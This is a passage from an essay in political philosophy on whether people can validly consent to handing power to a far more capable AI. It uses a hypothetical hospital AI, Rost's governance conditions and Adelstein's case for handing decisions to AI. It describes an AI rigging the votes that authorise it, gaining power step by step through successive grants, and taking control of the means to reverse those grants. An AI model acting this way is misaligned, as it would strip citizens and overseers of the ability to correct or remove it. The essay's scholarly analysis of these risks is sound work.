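No such outside judge exists for the constitution as a whole. According to Lawfare, a site on law and security, Nathan Darmon and Tom Reed have pointed out that no independent body settles disputes about what the document means. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the document makes Anthropic the one who decides, above the businesses and individuals that use Claude. The article argues that the question of who decides belongs instead to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object that constitutional language may hide who has the power to shape the AI.

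In Anthropic's defence, the constitution's highest priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. If training achieves this, Claude's judgements about power can still be corrected. But Anthropic would do most of the correcting, so it would still be deciding a question in which it has a stake.

### What a yes and a no prove

The asker's control over a vote matters to the extent that it changes the chance of each answer. Suppose that in a fair vote, the chance of a yes is 80% if residents truly support the hospital AI's request and 10% if they don't, where true support means that a majority would favour the request after a full and fair debate. If the AI runs the vote, those chances rise to 95% and 70% respectively. These figures are invented, but they fit the idea that an asker's advantages matter most when its case is weak.

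In a hypothetical example, the AI makes this request in 200 cities, and residents truly support it in 100 of them. If all the votes are fair, 80 of the supportive cities and 10 of the others say yes, so 80 of the 90 yeses (89%) reflect true support. If the AI runs all the votes, 95 of the supportive cities and 70 of the others say yes, so only 95 of the 165 yeses (58%) reflect true support.

| Who runs the vote | Belief in true support before the vote | After a yes | After a no |
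|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body | 50% | 89% | 18% |
| The AI | 50% | 58% | 14% |

A council that followed a fair vote would do what residents truly wanted in 170 of the 200 cities, compared with 125 if the AI ran the votes and about 100 if the council tossed a coin. The AI's vote is therefore better than chance, but a yes in it is very weak evidence of support. If the council initially thought there was a 30% chance that residents truly supported the request, a yes in a fair vote would raise this to 77%. A yes in the AI's vote would raise it only to 37%, so the council should still think that residents probably didn't support the request.

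A no in the AI's vote is slightly better evidence that residents don't support the request than a no in a fair vote, because they refused despite the AI's advantages. It is also much rarer. Of every 100 cities where residents don't truly support the request, 90 vote no in a fair vote and only 30 vote no when the AI runs it. The strength of this evidence also depends on why people vote no. Some residents who like the AI's work might vote no because they resent the way it asked. If this reduced the chance of a yes in supportive cities from 95% to 80%, the probability of true support after a no would be 40% instead of 14%.

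On these figures, a city should first remove the control that lets the AI get a yes without true support, because the 70% chance of such a yes causes almost all the damage. If independent auditors and a panel of residents could halve this chance to 35%, a yes would raise belief in true support to 73%. To match the fair vote's 89%, the chance would have to fall to about 12%. It would hardly matter if the AI still got a yes 95% of the time when residents did support it.

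A city could learn something from whether the AI agreed to a fair vote, provided the AI could forecast the result. Agreeing lowers the chance of a yes from 95% to 80% for an AI with true support and from 70% to 10% for one without it, so the second has more reason to refuse. If every AI with true support agreed to a fair vote and only one in five of the others did, agreement alone would raise the council's belief in true support from 50% to 83%. A yes in the fair vote would raise it to 98%.

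This works only while the AI can refuse a fair vote and run its own vote instead. If the city ignored every vote the AI ran, an AI without true support would also agree to a fair one, since a 10% chance of winning is better than none. The council could then learn nothing from the AI's agreement, but every vote that counted would be fair.

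## Whether people can validly consent to a far more capable asker

Suppose the hospital AI accepts a fair vote run by the independent bodies described above, and 55% of voters agree to give it 40% of the health budget. Suppose too that the AI is by now far better at planning health care than anyone in the city.

The city ran this vote without fault, but consent also requires understanding and an acceptable alternative. The vote binds the people who said no, and it may prevent everyone from saying no later.

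### What residents could choose instead

Some eighteenth-century writers held that people consent to their government by staying in the country. Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea, and who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board.

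Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, applies the same condition to technology companies, which might claim authority over users who accepted their terms. He argues that consent counts only if people have a reasonable alternative, and that giving up the digital world altogether is too great a sacrifice to be one. He adds that when one user agrees to share data, the company can also infer things about people who never agreed.

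Suppose patients wait 12 weeks for an operation under the hospital AI. They waited 18 weeks when officials did the planning, but the city has since dismissed those officials, and the wait would rise to 40 weeks if the AI stopped now. If voting no meant returning to 18 weeks, residents would have an acceptable alternative, even though it is longer than 12 weeks, but if it meant waiting 40 weeks, they would be much closer to Hume's passenger.

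A bad alternative doesn't always make consent invalid. A patient who will die without surgery can still consent to it, because the surgeon didn't cause the disease. But the extra 22 weeks exist only because the city came to depend on the AI.

Perhaps the city chose that dependence. A passenger who boarded while awake, knowing how long the voyage would last, can't complain in mid-ocean that she isn't free to leave. This seems right, but it means the consent has to date from the day the city dismissed its planners. Councils rarely put that kind of decision to a vote, and residents may not have noticed it. A city that wants valid consent should therefore ask residents while it still has an alternative, or rebuild one first.

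Hume thought people should obey governments whether or not they ever consented, because society couldn't survive without obedience. Similarly, residents of a city that depends on an AI would have good reason to follow its plans next week. That reason would be just as strong if they had voted no, so the vote adds nothing to it.

### The residents who voted no

Forty-five of every 100 voters refused. If turnout was 60%, the people who agreed make up only 33% of those entitled to vote.

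John Locke thought that people who join a political society agree at the outset to accept the majority's decisions. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, objects to treating a majority's consent as everyone's. Consent is attractive as a basis for authority because it puts people under another's power only by their own agreement, and the majority's agreement does not meet that condition for the outvoted minority.

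Voting doesn't obviously change this. A resident who votes no to prevent a change hasn't agreed to it. According to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, Simmons separates consenting from acts that people confuse with it, such as those that would be pointless for someone unwilling to consent. He allows that some acts can bind a person as consent would without being consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by arguing that express consent comes chiefly from seeking to vote. On that reading, a resident who registered years ago did agree to accept the city's votes. But she registered to be governed by a council she could help to vote out, and it is a stretch to say she accepted in advance whatever a majority might put in its place.

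*The Conditions for Majoritarian Obligation* (2015) recounts the sociologist Georg Simmel's puzzlement that people who lose votes usually accept the result without being forced to. The best justification for accepting it is fairness, which can bind even people who never consented. For example, a city needs one health budget even if its residents disagree about it, and a vote gives each of them the same say. A loser who rejects the result is claiming that her opinion should count for more than her neighbours'.

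Anyone who insists on individual consent has to reject much more than the hospital AI. Hardly any citizen has expressly consented to the state, and Simmons accepts that most states therefore lack the authority they claim. He also acknowledges that most theorists would consider an account of political obligation a failure if it implied that only a small minority of citizens were bound. The minority objection shows that a vote isn't consent, but it applies to the city council as much as to the AI.

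A fair vote can give what Lazar calls authorisation, a collective and weaker relative of consent. Like consent, it has to be informed and public, and people must be able to withdraw it. The ability to withdraw it matters most to the losers. It is fair to expect the 45 to accept defeat partly because they may win next time. Accepting defeat is a greater demand on psychiatric patients if the AI's plans disappoint them every year and they are too few to change the result. If there is no next vote, the argument from fairness is much weaker.

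### Understanding the arrangement and understanding the AI

Like surgical patients, residents need to know the risks and alternatives, but they could authorise the hospital AI without following its calculations. Under Lazar's standard, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those who hold power are entitled to it and are using it properly.

Meeting that standard rarely takes mathematics. Australia's "Robodebt" system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. A court case later revealed that the system had averaged their incomes, a rule the government had no right to apply. Anyone can understand that fault once they know the rule.

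One objection is that sick people would choose an unexplained treatment over an explained one that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. The hospital AI's choice of antibiotic meets these conditions reasonably well. Its division of money between cancer care and mental health doesn't, because no trial can show which division is right, and residents may not know whether the AI shares their interests.

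Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theorists of legitimate government have always assumed, without having to say so, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He tests this assumption by imagining a superintelligent system with strictly limited authority. People can override it and must reauthorise it periodically, and it sincerely tries to do its job. He asks whether this arrangement can meet six conditions.

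| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons behind decisions | Fails, and a remedy needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Nobody holds power over people that they can't effectively contest | Fails, and a remedy needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The system acts only where lower levels of government can't, within fixed limits | Fails, but institutions might repair it |
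| Resilience | Government can carry on if the system breaks down | Fails, but institutions might repair it |
| Accountability | The system explains itself, answers questions and can face sanctions | Depends mostly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |

Independent reviewers enforcing clear limits might repair subsidiarity, and several AI systems checking each other might repair resilience. The two failures that need new theory are harder to repair because they come from the gap in ability between people and AI. Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools to see how a system reasons, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of its reasoning and still not follow it. Better tools could fix opacity, and Rost says that if opacity were the only problem, legitimacy would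 become one of the failures whose repair depends on technical progress.

He also finds that safeguards start to fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly but still answer to legislators who can judge whether inflation is on target and replace the bank's leaders. Under a far more capable system, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on whether the overseers can judge its decisions, so the three safeguards may protect people little better than one, as in the earlier case of city staff who could take money back only through the AI's own systems.

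One might object that Rost gets his result by testing a superintelligence against standards written for people. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results under the same conditions, and that central banks largely meet the accountability condition. This seems enough to show that the test isn't rigged, though it doesn't show that citizens must be able to follow a ruler's reasoning in every field.

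How far his argument applies to the hospital AI depends on whether the city's auditors can tell a bad year from a good one without the AI's help. If they can, the city is in roughly a central bank's position, and informed consent is possible. If they can't, residents could know every term of the arrangement and still have nobody to tell them how risky it was.

### Knowing better and having the right to rule

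Even a system that nobody can understand may be worth obeying. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A resident with heart disease already has a reason to take the right drug, and she will probably do so more often if she follows her cardiologist's advice. On this view, the hospital AI might not need a vote. But Raz allowed that on some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

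Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, because people can judge an authority's record without understanding its reasoning. But they need something to compare the record with, and a far more capable system could shape the measures they use. While the hospital AI spends 10% or even 40% of the budget, residents can compare its results with those of the officials who spend the rest. If it spent the whole budget, there would be no officials left to compare it with, so residents would be least able to judge its record when it had the most power.

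The political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A dietitian may know what you should eat without having any right to make you eat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes theoretical authorities, who can advise people about their duties, from practical ones, who can impose duties.

Estlund's point is strong against an AI that claims power because it is wise, but it doesn't defeat the claim of an AI that wins a fair vote. Voters may reasonably give an expert the last word, and the AI's record would be a good reason to do so. His argument shows that the right to decide must come from something other than expertise. If it comes from the vote, defects in the vote matter however good the AI is.

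### A yes that removes the power to say no

Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* that a people can appoint a government but can't give away its sovereignty. It can agree with what its ruler wants now, but it can't promise to want whatever he wants later. A people that simply promised to obey could no longer decide anything as a people. Residents could therefore approve the AI's budget for next year, or appoint it until they choose otherwise, but couldn't approve all its future budgets in advance.

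This argument relies on Rousseau's idea that a people has a general will, which many readers doubt. John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) against selling oneself into slavery rests on weaker assumptions. Mill thought that others should normally respect a person's choices because her freedom matters. Someone who sells herself uses her freedom once to give up all later use of it, so respect for freedom gives nobody a reason to enforce the sale.

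People make valid choices that they can't undo, such as donating a kidney, and the donor can still make decisions about everything else. Similarly, a city that permanently gave the AI 40% of its health budget would be far from slavery. The grant would be more like a very long lease, which is often unwise but which residents could still regulate, tax or buy back. Mill's argument applies only if the AI also gains control of what residents would need to undo the grant, such as the payments, the records and the rules for future votes.

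Power could pass to an AI through votes that are each unobjectionable. Rost describes how legislators who see a system perform well may hand it one field after another, with proper authorisation each time, until they have lost far more than anyone voted to give up. Crises speed this up, because people tend to approve an emergency measure afterwards if it worked. *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the related point that a short period of entrenched power can provide the means to extend it.

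The Romans knew this danger. When they appointed a dictator to deal with an emergency, he served for at most six months and only to preserve the constitution. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. But by 44 BC Julius Caesar held the office for life. Rost attributes the early success partly to society's ability to enforce the expectation that dictators would give power back. A far more capable AI might not need to fear that enforcement.

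A permanent yes also binds people who never voted. If 3% of the hospital AI's city dies or moves away each year and newcomers take their place, about 54% of the original residents remain after twenty years. If the original vote was 55% in favour and everyone took part, only about 30% of the residents at that point would have agreed to the arrangement. Ordinary laws also bind newcomers, but newcomers can repeal them.

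### The case for handing over anyway

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. He reasons that developers can try to make an AI virtuous, whereas humans evolved through a process with no such goal. AI could also become far better at difficult decisions and make them fast enough for a rapidly changing world. He adds that nearly all past societies committed grave wrongs that seemed normal to them, and that it would be suspicious if ours were an exception.

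He thinks advice alone wouldn't be enough. People who come to believe that eating meat is wrong rarely stop, and they would probably also ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. Giving people a veto over a much wiser system would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

Adelstein also thinks people overstate what they would lose. They already hand decisions to elected representatives, and nobody demands a public vote on which cancer treatments to develop. If most future minds are digital and human rulers neglect them, human control could disenfranchise far more beings than it protects. Humans might keep control of the solar system while AI decided how to use more distant resources.

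He sets demanding conditions. The AI must be free of hidden schemes, good at philosophy, coherent, highly intelligent, willing to revise its values and tested on smaller decisions first. A version of the argument applies to the hospital AI even without digital minds. Suppose it would prevent 200 deaths a year that officials wouldn't. If residents kept control for the sake of self-government, 200 more people would die each year, and those people might not agree to that.

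This is a powerful reason to vote yes, but a weaker reason to skip the vote or accept an uninformed yes. Developing a cancer treatment is a task, while dividing a city's health budget is governing, and people have more reason to want a say in governing. Readers of Forethought's newsletter also worried that whoever controls the AI systems could make them appear virtuous until people handed over power. Adelstein replied that an AI controlled by a company or a state presumably wouldn't be virtuous. That is true by his definition, but voters would still have to find out whether their AI is virtuous.

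None of Adelstein's conditions concerns the people who would be governed, and his argument about advice creates a problem for consent. He wants AI to have the final say partly because people would refuse some of its most important recommendations. A general yes vote would then cover decisions that the same voters would have rejected one at a time. Their consent would be informed only if they knew this, in which case they might well vote no.

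He could answer that people have reason to do what they would want after careful reflection, and that a wise AI would act on those same wants. This might make the AI's decisions good, but it wouldn't mean people had consented to them, since they may never have actually accepted what they would accept on reflection.

The underlying disagreement is about what self-government is for. Adelstein finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Lazar thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, because living as equals and governing themselves matter too. He compares a society that follows rulers whose reasons it can't know to someone who lives by horoscopes and happens to do well but isn't directing her own life. Anyone who gives self-government even moderate weight for its own sake can accept a handover to save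 lives and still want to be able to end it.

### Tying oneself to the mast

On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein discussed whether we should be able to take control back or should "tie ourselves to the mast". The image comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore his pleas for release.

The argument for making a handover irreversible is that being able to reverse it can defeat its purpose. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo imagines the United States and China wanting to promise to respect each other's sovereignty for good. Neither can trust the other's future leaders, but both might trust AI systems trained to enforce the agreement. The promise would be worth much less if either side could switch those systems off. A city could have a similar reason to bind itself, for instance to protect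 spending on psychiatric patients from a majority that might cut it in a bad year.

People may also take powers back by mistake. Suppose 100 cities give an AI control of their health budgets, and it does better than officials in 90 and worse in 10. If the cities can reverse the decision, residents end 8 of the 10 bad arrangements, but a scandal or scare also leads them to end 18 of the 90 good ones. If each good arrangement gives a city 10 units of benefit, ending those 18 loses 180 units. Reversibility is then better overall only if each bad arrangement does more than 22.5 units of harm, over twice the benefit of a good one, so an irreversible handover isn't absurd.

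However, the calculation assumes that a city never corrects a mistaken reversal. If the 18 cities gave the AI its powers back halfway through the period, they would lose only half the benefits, and reversibility would be worthwhile once a bad arrangement caused harm greater than 11.25. A city with a bad irreversible arrangement could not correct it, and its losses could keep growing.

Odysseus is also a better model for a temporary commitment than for a permanent one. He chose the purpose himself, and his own crew tied him up and released him once the ship had passed the Sirens. A rule that the city can change only slowly, for example after two votes a year apart, could give the psychiatric patients most of the protection they need. Kokotajlo's treaty is a harder case, because a country can still leave if the exit is slow. But an enforcer that had power over two governments and that nobody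 could correct would need a far better record than any existing system has.

Adelstein himself does not argue for binding people in advance to refuse a handover. He notes that keeping power in human hands can also lead to permanent mistakes, and he doubts that it is obviously the safer starting point. But he thinks an early handover should be reversible through a legal process, something like a constitutional convention.

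### Taking the decisions back

A legal process for returning control is useful only if people can still do the work they get back. An online essay titled *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might return control themselves. They might conclude that people had handed it over without enough consensus, or they might finish a limited task such as ending a dangerous crisis. They might also be unable to go further without becoming more capable than is safe, or discover that their own values were faulty and be honest enough to step aside. The essay therefore recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place.

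A commenter replied that institutions can formally survive while the people in them lose the skill to use their power. In the essay, people mostly advise the AI and review its proposals. This gives them practice at judging solutions but not at producing them under pressure. The hardest decisions, which taught people judgement, tend to go to the AI first. Reviewers may go on sounding competent long after they have lost the ability to produce solutions themselves, and while the AI does well, maintaining that ability looks wasteful.

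The commenter offered no data, but the mechanism is plausible and could easily occur in the hospital AI's city. The city's finance committee might approve the AI's plan every year and, after ten years, have no members who had ever drawn up a plan. Kokotajlo compares such an arrangement to a child king whose trusted vizier really runs the kingdom. Residents would still have the right to vote no, but they would depend on the AI as much as if they had given up that right.

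The city could protect itself by having officials plan part of the AI's share without the AI's help. In the earlier example of a $500 million health budget, a tenth of the AI's 40% share is $20 million a year. If the officials got 5% less value from that money, the city would lose about $1 million a year, or 0.2% of the health budget. Residents would also keep the comparison they need to judge the AI's record. The officials would have to make some of the difficult decisions, such as closing a ward, and rotate through different services. Otherwise, they would stay in practice only at the easy decisions.

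The officials could fall further behind the AI either because they were losing skill or because the AI was improving. Comparing their results with their own earlier ones would help show which was happening. If the officials were getting worse, the city could hire and train people while it still had someone to teach them.
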